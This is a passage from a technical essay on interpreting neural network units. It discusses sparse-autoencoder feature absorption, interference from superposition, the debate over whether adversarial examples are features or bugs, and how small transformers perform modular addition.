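Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let δ run from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. On "short", the S latent's activation is then 1 − δ and the other latent's is 1, while the other latent's direction becomes w + δs. The reconstruction is

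(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w,

so it is perfect for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

Most autoencoders also fix the length of each direction at 1, which makes the reduction smaller. The "short" latent then has to fire at √2 to reproduce w + s, so full absorption still lowers the total, from 2 to about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in artificial data with four known features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. They then made the second feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only when the first, present in 25%, did, as "short" occurs only among words that start with S. The autoencoder trained on this data learned absorption. In 10,000 inputs, separate latents for these two features would fire 2,500 + 500 = 3,000 times, while absorption would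 reduce the total to 2,500.

A latent can also fire weakly on an input instead of missing it entirely. When the strength of the first feature varied from input to input, its latent usually fired at 1.00 but dropped to 0.22 when both features were present at full strength. It dropped to 0.12 when the first feature was at 90% of full strength, and didn't fire at 75%. So if a "starts with S" latent responds to "short" at a fifth of its normal strength, it may be making a small correction to what the other latent supplies. The weak response doesn't necessarily indicate lower confidence that the word starts with S.

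### Three readings of the gap

The first reading is that latent 6510 detects words starting with S badly. If that fully explained its misses, they should have little to do with which other latents are active. We might expect them on words where the probe's own signal is weak, since those are hard for any detector. But on "short", the probe succeeds and another latent supplies the letter, which fits absorption much better.

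On the second reading, the latent accurately detects "starts with S, unless another latent covers it". In the artificial data, this describes the latent exactly, because its encoder gives the second feature a negative weight. For latent 6510, the description is too vague until someone specifies the other latents. A researcher could list the latents whose directions have a positive component along the probe's direction, then test on new words whether 6510 fails to activate when they do.

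Each latent on such a list takes 14 bits to name, because there are 16,384 to choose from. If each exception removed saves about 5.6 bits, as in the French example, a named latent would have to account for at least three misses to save more bits than it adds. A latent for a common word could easily do this, but one for a rare word might not.

Correcting the latent also favours the second reading. If a researcher raises the S latent's activation on "short" to its usual value, the reconstruction becomes 2s + w (right-hand column of the table), which contains the first letter twice. By the standard of use, then, the latent should be inactive on "short", but only because this dictionary also contains the latent for "short".

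The third reading is that the gap is an artefact of the sparsity penalty. Researchers can test this by changing the autoencoder while keeping the model fixed. Bussmann and colleagues did this with a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A 25,000-latent autoencoder with a different training objective again had a latent for female names without these gaps, and it also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

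The second and third readings are compatible because they are about different things. "Female words except Lily" accurately describes one latent, but researchers would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. For absorbed words, the fault lies with the tool, or with the researcher who mistakes the latent's gaps for gaps in the model.

Absorption explains why a latent doesn't fire where its description applies, but not why it fires elsewhere, as Zhang and colleagues' latent for "b" did on "getBean".

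Whether the tool or the model is at fault still matters in practice. Chanin and colleagues worry about someone who uses a latent to monitor a model for bias or deception. The latent could look reliable in a sample of examples but fail to activate on an arbitrary subset of cases that the model represented correctly.

### Information outside the dictionary

Sometimes no latent covers the missing case, because the reconstruction has lost the information. For a probe with direction p,

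p · h = f₁(p · d₁) + f₂(p · d₂) + … + p · c + p · (h − ĥ).

Each latent's term shows how much that latent contributes to the probe's reading, and the last term shows how much the reconstruction error contributes. If the S latent misses a word and the last term is large, the autoencoder has failed to reconstruct the first letter, so searching the other latents will not find it.

This error is often large. Two of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, which averaged 40 active latents per token, left 28% and 30% of the variance in the model's vectors unexplained. Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in their small model with reconstructions from 4,096 latents and recovered 79% of the loss. With 131,072 latents and different training settings, they recovered 94.5%. They expect a long tail of features, with each further gain taking more latents than the last.

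Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that some of the reconstruction error is not linearly decomposable, meaning that it doesn't break down into fixed directions of the kind an autoencoder uses. A larger dictionary would eventually capture error that consisted only of rare features, but adding more latents of the same sort may never capture this part. A miss caused by this part of the error would also be the tool's fault, but for a different reason from absorption, which can occur even when the reconstruction is perfect.

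Because of the reconstruction error, replacing h with ĥ can change what the model does. Chanin and colleagues therefore added the error back to ĥ in their ablations, so that removing a latent was the only change.

Even when the model uses a concept, the latent for it may point in a slightly different direction from the model's own. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this misalignment could make a latent behave inconsistently when it fires weakly. When their Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% at activations above 5. Misalignment might explain some of the weak firings on other text.

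### Autoencoders that keep the general latent

The autoencoder that kept Lily among the female names was a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each containing the previous one. The version for Gemma-2-2B has five dictionaries. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct h on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

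Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary, which lacks the "short" latent, reconstructs that word badly, so the missed case now raises the loss. But if both latents belong to the same group, every dictionary contains either both or neither, so training encourages absorption as much as before.

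With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary one needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. The drop in absorption is strong evidence that most of the missed cases came from the training objective, since the model and text were the same for both autoencoders. But this evidence covers only first letters, and other hierarchies might respond differently.

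Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs using more than 200 autoencoders. They extended the absorption measure to all layers, to latents that are only partly suppressed, and to cases where several latents share the missing information. Matryoshka autoencoders again scored best on absorption but did slightly worse on the traditional comparison of reconstruction and sparsity. Someone who chose an autoencoder by that comparison alone could end up with latents that miss more cases.

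Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders has weakened. Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench's general measures of quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Bussmann and colleagues had relied on two of these measures, which test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. Both failed several checks. On some settings, their scores fell as training continued, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, because it diagnoses one specific fault.

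Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. A small improvement reported from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that a newer design is better, including at reducing absorption.

Several newer designs make that claim or address the same problem. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to penalties that treat each input separately, and adds a term that encourages consistency across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) is designed to learn the hierarchy of general and specific features directly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an autoencoder on matching pursuit, a method that chooses one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next.

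*HiPACE* (2026) asks when absorption is the cheaper code, but uses the word for something close to the opposite. In its example, an autoencoder keeps a direction for "fruit" and loses the distinctions between apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k specific features are active together and each adds a detail of size α. One latent for the family costs λ in penalty and leaves an error of kα², while separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. The two costs are equal when

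λ = α²k / (k − 1),

which is the threshold *HiPACE* gives. With k = 2 and α = 0.5 it is 0.5, and above that the single latent is cheaper. A "pear" latent might then be missing because the penalty was too high, even if the model distinguishes pears perfectly well.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training, despite its better hierarchies, doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear in every run or at every level of sparsity. If a gap in a latent appears in one run but not in the next, we can't infer much about the model from it.

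### Giraffes, or size and furriness?

In absorption, the model does use the concept the latent was named after. Lucius Bushnaq, in the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, raised the more basic doubt that a latent can match a concept in the data that the model never uses in its computation.

He imagines a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal they describe. An autoencoder trained on the drawing layers would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might have a latent for "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data had included no unicorns.

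The sparsity penalty favors a "giraffe" latent because the autoencoder can then represent a giraffe with one active latent instead of dozens. Bushnaq argues that a sparsity penalty usually discourages the variables that are good for computing. Temperature and volume, for example, are useful in physics because they can occur in any combination. Both are nearly always present, whereas a "giraffe" latent is inactive most of the time.

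Suppose the giraffe latent in this network misses a very small giraffe. We could say that it detects giraffes badly or that it detects full-grown giraffes accurately. On Bushnaq's account, neither description would explain how the network draws. A better test would be to change only the size in the network's vector and see whether only the drawing's size changes, including for combinations of attributes that no real animal has.

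The commenter nostalgebraist accepted the argument for this network but doubted that it applies to language models. The drawing network does one thing, and fifty numbers describe it completely. A language model can do a vast number of things but does roughly one of them on any given input. It does not need to represent the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the state of a computer program all at once. So even if the variables within each task are always active together, they are inactive during other tasks, and an autoencoder could find them.

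On this view, the limited size of the dictionary also helps the autoencoder learn the underlying variables, even though the penalty favours specific cases. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks like drawing animals, each with 50 underlying variables and 1,000 specific cases. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has room for the 50,000 variables but not for the million specific cases.

That second pressure weakens as dictionaries grow, and Karvonen and colleagues have already tested published dictionaries with a million latents. Bussmann and colleagues describe a related fault, in which an autoencoder learns "red triangle" as one latent although the model represents "red" and "triangle" separately. They report that such faults get worse in larger dictionaries. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent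 new concepts.

The reply makes it plausible that autoencoders sometimes find a language model's own variables, but it can't show that a particular latent is one of them. A model could also use both kinds of variable. For example, one later component might retrieve facts about elephants while another uses only their size. The "elephant" latent would then help explain the first component but be a poor unit for explaining the second. Telling which of these cases holds requires testing what the later components respond to.

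### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If latents merely reflect patterns in the text, an autoencoder should also find them in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the result. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on apparently arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

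Sam Marks described a similar experiment in the comments under the dialogue. He and his collaborators randomised the weights of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The most interesting latents again fired on single tokens, but most latents fired on more than 10% of tokens with no visible pattern. When they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start), some latents fired on closely related words such as "make", "makes" and "making".

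Both results suggest that the richer latents in trained models depend on what the models learned. Marks gave a further reason to expect this. Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning almost every pattern in the text, so the model's concepts should largely match the patterns in the data.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They scored model-written descriptions of the latents by fuzzing, the marked-token test. In the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a token instead received a new random embedding. Trained and random networks' scores differed more in the smallest models, which may explain why the two earlier experiments gave clearer results.

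The latents differed despite their similar scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents there stood for more abstract concepts, but it generally stayed low in random networks. Latents in the random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, and they score well.

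A latent that fires on one word can therefore fit its description almost perfectly without showing that the model learned anything about the word. A latent for "starts with S" is better evidence of learning, because a fully random network would not be expected to give similar vectors to words that share a first letter. But the latent's fit to its description could not show that the model used the letter, so that evidence had to come from the ablations on "short".

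Another control randomises the autoencoder instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest on a real model. These autoencoders came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a classifier could use the five best latents for a concept. A classifier can therefore easily recover information about a concept from a few latents whose directions were never fitted to the model. We would expect such a latent to miss some of the concept's cases, so its misses are not evidence of a fault in the model.

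## When is an error just an error?

An autoencoder is a tool that researchers add to a model, so its faults aren't the model's. But a model's own units can make errors too. Superposition is a good reason to expect them, because overlap between features makes it hard for a unit to do even one simple job perfectly.

### How overlapping features cause errors

In n dimensions, only n directions can all be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network that allows a little overlap can store far more features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the resulting errors, which they call interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

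Suppose each feature j has a direction dⱼ of length 1, and gⱼ measures how strongly the feature is present. The model's vector h is the sum of all the gⱼdⱼ. A unit that looks for feature i by measuring h along dᵢ then reads

dᵢ · h = gᵢ + Σ gⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ),

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is what the unit ought to report, and the sum is interference. If a unit reads the direction for French, and this direction overlaps by 0.2 with the one for chess notation, then an English text full of chess notation gives a reading of 0.2 with no French in it.

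A network can remove small false readings by subtracting a constant, say 0.25, and setting negative results to zero. The chess text then gives 0, and ordinary French gives 0.75. But if two such neighbours are active at once, the reading is 0.4, and 0.15 remains after the subtraction. French with a strength of 0.2 is lost, because its reading is the same as that of the chess text. Overlaps can also be negative. If French has a strength of 0.4 while a feature with an overlap of −0.2 is fully active, the reading falls to 0.2 and the French is lost again. Interference can therefore cause misses as well as extra firings, whereas a second job explains only extra firings.

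Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in real language models, and signs that combining neurons can compensate for it. Three neurons in one layer each fire on "social security" and on many other phrases, which differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other text the researchers observed. Each neuron alone is a poor detector of the phrase, but its false firings do little harm because the other two don't share them.

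They also found large input weights and strongly negative constants, the combination you would expect from superposition, mainly in the first quarter of the layers. "X, done badly" is therefore a more plausible reading of an early neuron that detects a phrase than of a middle-layer neuron that detects a whole language. Detecting a language may be useful enough to have a dedicated neuron.

### Why training leaves the errors in

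Training leads to interference when storing an extra feature lowers the loss by more than the resulting errors raise it. In one of Elhage and colleagues' simplest cases, two features share a single dimension. The network stores the first as 1 and the second as −1, so h = g₁ − g₂. Two units then output max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Both units are right when only one feature is present, but when both features are fully present, h is 0 and neither unit fires.

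To see when this pays, suppose that each feature is either fully present or absent, that it is present on a share p of inputs independently of the other, and that the loss is the squared error. Sharing the dimension goes wrong only when both features are present, and then each unit is off by 1, so the average loss is 2p². If the network gives the dimension to one feature instead, the best it can do for the other is to output the average, p, every time, which costs p(1 − p). Sharing is cheaper when

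2p² < p(1 − p),

which means when p is below one third. With p at 5%, sharing costs 0.005 and dropping a feature costs 0.0475. Training would settle on two units that fail whenever both features are present. More training wouldn't repair them, because the network has nowhere else to put the second feature.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If they are right, "doing X badly" has a definite meaning, which is that a unit's output differs from that of its counterpart in the larger network. But nobody can inspect that imagined network, and actual larger models are an imperfect guide to it because they sometimes have several narrower neurons where a smaller model has one coarse neuron.

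### A pattern without a purpose

Suppose the first of the two units detects French and the second detects chess notation. A researcher studying the French unit would find that it fires on French unless the text also contains chess notation. By every test of fit, "French without chess notation" is an excellent X′, because it fits every input, would hold up on a fresh sample, and takes perhaps only 10 or 20 bits more to state than "French".

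The unit's silence on French chess commentary serves no purpose. It makes the network's output worse every time, so a unit that fired there would lower the loss. Hesse and colleagues' hand-built motion detector is also silent in some cases, when things move both ways at once, but that silence comes from a subtraction that is part of the design.

So errors can follow a simple rule and still be errors. If a short clause removes most of the exceptions, they have a common cause, but that cause may be a lack of space in the network. The clause still belongs in a description meant to predict when the unit fires. A description of what the unit contributes to the model would be more accurate as "detects French, but chess notation interferes".

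*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note by researchers at Anthropic, gives an example from a trained one-layer model. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so the harm is small. The researchers attribute the connection to superposition, because the model has to fit all its connections into 256 dimensions.

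This example is a connection between tokens, not a misfiring unit, but it shows that a trained model can contain something strong and systematic that only does harm. The same note reports that the connections with the largest effects on the output are overwhelmingly helpful, with effects about ten times those of any harmful connection. If the residuals of units behave similarly, a residual with a large effect on the output is unlikely to be mere interference, though a single tiny model is weak support for that.

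### Does the residual help the model?

Fit alone can't distinguish a purpose from a side effect, so researchers also need to test whether the residual helps the model. The two replacements described earlier for the French unit can test this. Replacing the unit's activations with the explanation's predictions removes the residual, and swapping activations between French words shuffles the residuals among inputs for which X makes the same prediction.

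In that example, removing the residuals raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.04. If shuffling them raises it to 2.07, the residuals probably carry information that the model uses. If shuffling them leaves it at 2.00, the rise to 2.04 was only a side effect of the replacement. If removing the residuals had lowered the loss to 1.99, they would have been making the model's predictions worse.

Once researchers have a rule for some of the exceptions, they can restore only the part of the residual that the rule predicts. Suppose they restore only the French unit's misses before a switch to English, and the loss falls from 2.04 to 2.005. Then the rule covers most of the useful part of the residual. If the rule predicts half of the residual but restoring that half doesn't change the loss, the rule describes a pattern that the model doesn't use.

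These tests can make an error look useful if another part of the model corrects it. Say the French unit reads 0.2 too high on chess notation, and a later layer subtracts 0.2 whenever the chess feature is active. With the error in place, the later layer gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, which is right. If researchers remove only the error, it gets −0.2 and the loss rises. The model would do just as well without either the error or the correction, and researchers could confirm this by removing both. If they can't locate the correction, they could test this by retraining the later layers with the error removed.

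A small average effect also takes a lot of text to measure. The Anthropic researchers found that a single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they used a billion tokens to measure the overall effects of a random sample of connections. A residual that helps on recipes and hurts on news could look useless on a mixture of the two.

The scale on which researchers report the result also matters, because a valuable residual can look negligible on some scales. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced vectors inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The reconstructions avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the vectors to zero. The residual looks negligible on that scale, even though the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

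### Combining the two tests

The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | The residual helps the model | The residual doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A rule predicts the residual | The unit does X′. This can mislead if later layers are only correcting for an error. | The unit does X badly, perhaps because of interference. This can mislead if the test text lacks the cases where the residual helps. |
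| No known rule predicts it | The unit probably does an X′ that nobody has described. This can mislead if the test itself disrupts the model. | The unit does X with some noise. This can mislead if the search for a rule was weak or the effect too small to measure. |

The evidence can show at most that the exceptions follow no known rule. A network usually involves no chance until it picks the next token, so the same text gives the same activations. Someone who knew every feature and every overlap could calculate the interference exactly. Exceptions look random when they depend on features the researcher hasn't found.

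A residual that nobody can predict may still affect the model's performance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error of autoencoders for a Gemma model into a part that a linear formula can predict and a part that it can't. It then added each part back to the reconstruction and measured the loss. Both parts affected the loss roughly in proportion to their size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the predictable part. The paper studied the error of whole reconstructions, not of single units, but its result is a good reason not to assume that an unpredictable residual is useless.

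Residuals that are both predictable and useful are the hardest to interpret, because interference can also be useful. Elhage and colleagues treat interference as harmful, which makes sense for features that rarely occur together. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that the interference adds to the correct reading.

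For example, if the directions for "this text is in French" and "this text mentions France" overlap by 0.2, every mention of France slightly raises the French reading. This is an error in an English travel guide, but on average it may improve the model's predictions, as the French neuron's firing on French names may. A unit whose extra firing helps in this way does X′, which here means collecting evidence that the text is in French. An accidental overlap would produce the same firing, so researchers would have to measure whether the firing improves predictions.

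### Images with the wrong labels

Researchers have had the same argument about whole networks that classify images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network misclassifies it, for instance by calling a dog a frog. Most researchers regarded these misclassifications as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them come from patterns that people can't see but that predict the right label on ordinary images.

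To test this, they took the training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for each image. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a restricted version of ImageNet.

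These are the new networks' accuracies on the normal test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. In the last row, every dog might carry the label "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call normal dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, and these must have contained patterns that real frogs share. When the first network called an altered dog a frog, it was using one of those patterns correctly. That was a mistake if its job was to recognise visible shapes, but training had rewarded it for using anything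 that predicts the label.

The result with random labels is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the alterations also carried faint traces of patterns that survive small changes to an image and that people would be expected to see. These traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of the 88% Goh examined. They can't explain the result with fixed labels in the same way, because there the visible patterns point to the wrong answer.

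People may also be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance on most of them. So whether a network's answer looks like an error can depend partly on how closely people look.

### Adversarial examples that are plain bugs

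Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial examples are simply errors. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still classified them correctly. The altered images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of images made with the standard method.

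He then repeated the retraining experiment, moving every label to the next class in the list. A new network trained on images altered by the standard method classified 23.7% of normal images correctly. One trained on his images classified only 2.5% correctly and put 75.9% in the next class in the list. It had learned from the labels to call dogs frogs. His alterations contained nothing useful about frogs, so the first network's answers to them were plain errors.

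In another experiment, Nakkiran showed one way such errors can arise. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. After training until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, the network changed its answer on almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01. The network was robust if he stopped training after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by learning the wrong labels one by one.

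A unit could acquire exceptions in the same way, by helping the model memorise accidental details of its training text. Such a residual would lower the loss on that text but leave it unchanged, or raise it, on other text. Researchers should therefore measure the residual's usefulness on text the model has never seen.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the finding in a reply published with Nakkiran's article. They wrote that they had meant to show only that useful patterns exist and cause some adversarial examples, not that they cause all of them. They added that his alterations did not fool other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them. They took this as further evidence that an alteration fools many networks when they have all learned the same useful pattern.

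### Interference as a cause of adversarial examples

Superposition offers a different explanation for adversarial examples, one that treats them more like errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that thresholds protect a network against ordinary amounts of interference but not against an attacker who deliberately adds it up. Suppose an attacker activates fifty neighbours of the French feature at a strength of 0.05 each, and each overlaps with it by 0.2. Every neighbour adds only 0.01, but together they add 0.5, which passes the threshold of 0.25 even though the input contains no French and only faint traces of anything else.

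In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks generally rose with the amount of superposition, and that training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. For the image network ResNet-18, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct its activations. Reconstruction was better for versions trained to resist attacks. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their experiments support only the claim that it is one cause.

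In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether the overlaps predict the attacks. In their small networks, they could calculate the most effective alteration from the overlaps between classes. A standard attack found alterations that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one. When a network had enough dimensions to give each class its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They found the same kind of structure in larger image classifiers, where it weakened as the classifiers got more dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, though other things can cause them too.

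One of Ilyas and colleagues' arguments is that an attack fools two networks because both have learned the same useful pattern. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same kind of data from different random starts. When the features in the data were independent, the two networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on the other. When correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. This weakens the argument, because it shows that networks can also share an error when their features overlap in the same way. The retraining experiment remains the better evidence for useful patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain that experiment, since an attack activates mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, but they didn't test this.

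The same reasoning applies to a unit's exceptions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they describe as very preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks from different random starts. The connections that lowered the loss matched across the two networks, but those due to interference did not. A researcher could train a second model and look for a unit that does the same job. If the French unit in the second model has no trouble with chess notation, the first unit's misses were probably accidents of how that model arranged its features. If both units have trouble with it, the misses may still be errors, because the pattern of overlaps between classes in Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers was also much the same across training runs. The researcher would then have to measure whether the misses help the model.

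## Can the weights settle the question?

So far, the evidence for X or X′ has mostly come from running a network on chosen inputs and altering its activations. But the weights determine everything a network does, so in principle a researcher could work out a unit's job from them instead of guessing from examples. The check on head 10.7's weights was a step toward this. Researchers can go much further with a very small network that does arithmetic, because they know the right answer for every input and can run the network on every input.

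### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. After long training, it also added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

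They found that the network places the numbers on a circle. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. A sum above 112 goes past a full turn and ends up at the same point as its remainder. To add two numbers, the network only has to add their angles, using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and a similar one for the sine, with wa and wb in place of a and b. The attention heads and the MLP compute these products. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

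cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One frequency doesn't clearly pick out the correct answer. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the point lands almost where it started. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, it would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

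This account fits the network closely but not perfectly. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the formulas that represent cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%. The loss was already tiny, so the network's answers hardly changed. Still, by the test from the previous section, the parts they removed were harmful, and the network was doing addition on a circle slightly badly.

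The network was much worse at addition earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, it built the circle mechanism, but its loss on unseen sums stayed high. A version restricted to the five key frequencies began to improve well before the intact network did. The intact network started to answer unseen sums correctly only when it shed its memorised solution. A researcher who judged the network by its answers to unseen sums during the middle period would have concluded that it couldn't add, when it was already building a mechanism for adding and the memorised solution was interfering with the result.

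### From multiplication to areas under a curve

Nanda and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every possible input and confirmed that its output matched the formula, but they had not explained how the layer multiplies sines and cosines. A neuron adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, which isn't multiplication.

Lawrence Chan, a co-author, later guessed that the layer computes a product as the difference between two squares, as in the earlier example of neurons that respond to a sum. Several neurons can approximate the squaring curve with straight segments. On this account, the layer multiplies approximately, and any gap between the segments and the curve is an error.

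Chan then took part in a study that found something else. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined a simpler relative of the first network. It adds modulo 59, and its attention is fixed so that the MLP receives the average of the two numbers' points. That average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It lies on a line through the centre at half the angle the network needs, so the MLP has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had already described this method in 2023 and called it the "pizza" algorithm, to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found.

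Write s for the half angle w(a + b)/2. Apart from scaling, each neuron has a phase φ, outputs max(0, cos(s + φ)), and passes this on to answer c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues showed that the sum over all the neurons of one frequency approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. An integral is the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one narrow rectangle of that area. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, and the size of its weights determines the width.

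The integral works because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates new waves:

max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − …

The third term has twice the original frequency. Multiplying by another wave of that doubled frequency and integrating cancels every other term. So the cut-off at zero doubles the angle. Chan had earlier guessed that the cut-off was a crude way to approximate a curve.

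Under the old account, a single neuron multiplies poorly, and only the whole layer multiplies reasonably well. Under the new one, each neuron computes one rectangle almost exactly, and the error arises because the rectangles are limited in number and unevenly spaced. Five neurons with evenly spaced phases would keep the error within about 11% of the integral's maximum. The network has 512 neurons for its four main frequencies, and the measured errors were 3% to 5%.

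The new account also predicts that the phase in a neuron's output weights should be twice the phase in its input weights, which the old account gave no reason to expect. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this relationship held with an R² above 0.99 (R² is the share of the variation that a formula explains). They then trained another 150 networks from different random starts, and the account describes most of the 151 well, but not all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from neurons with a mostly constant input. Across those 100, the integration errors stayed below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

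### A second frequency that had a job

The pizza method has a weakness. If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, and the scores become too small to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. According to the formula from Zhong and colleagues, the scores should be proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Yet the clock formula, which leaves out the first factor, explained the network's scores better than this pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86), even though the network cannot run the clock algorithm.

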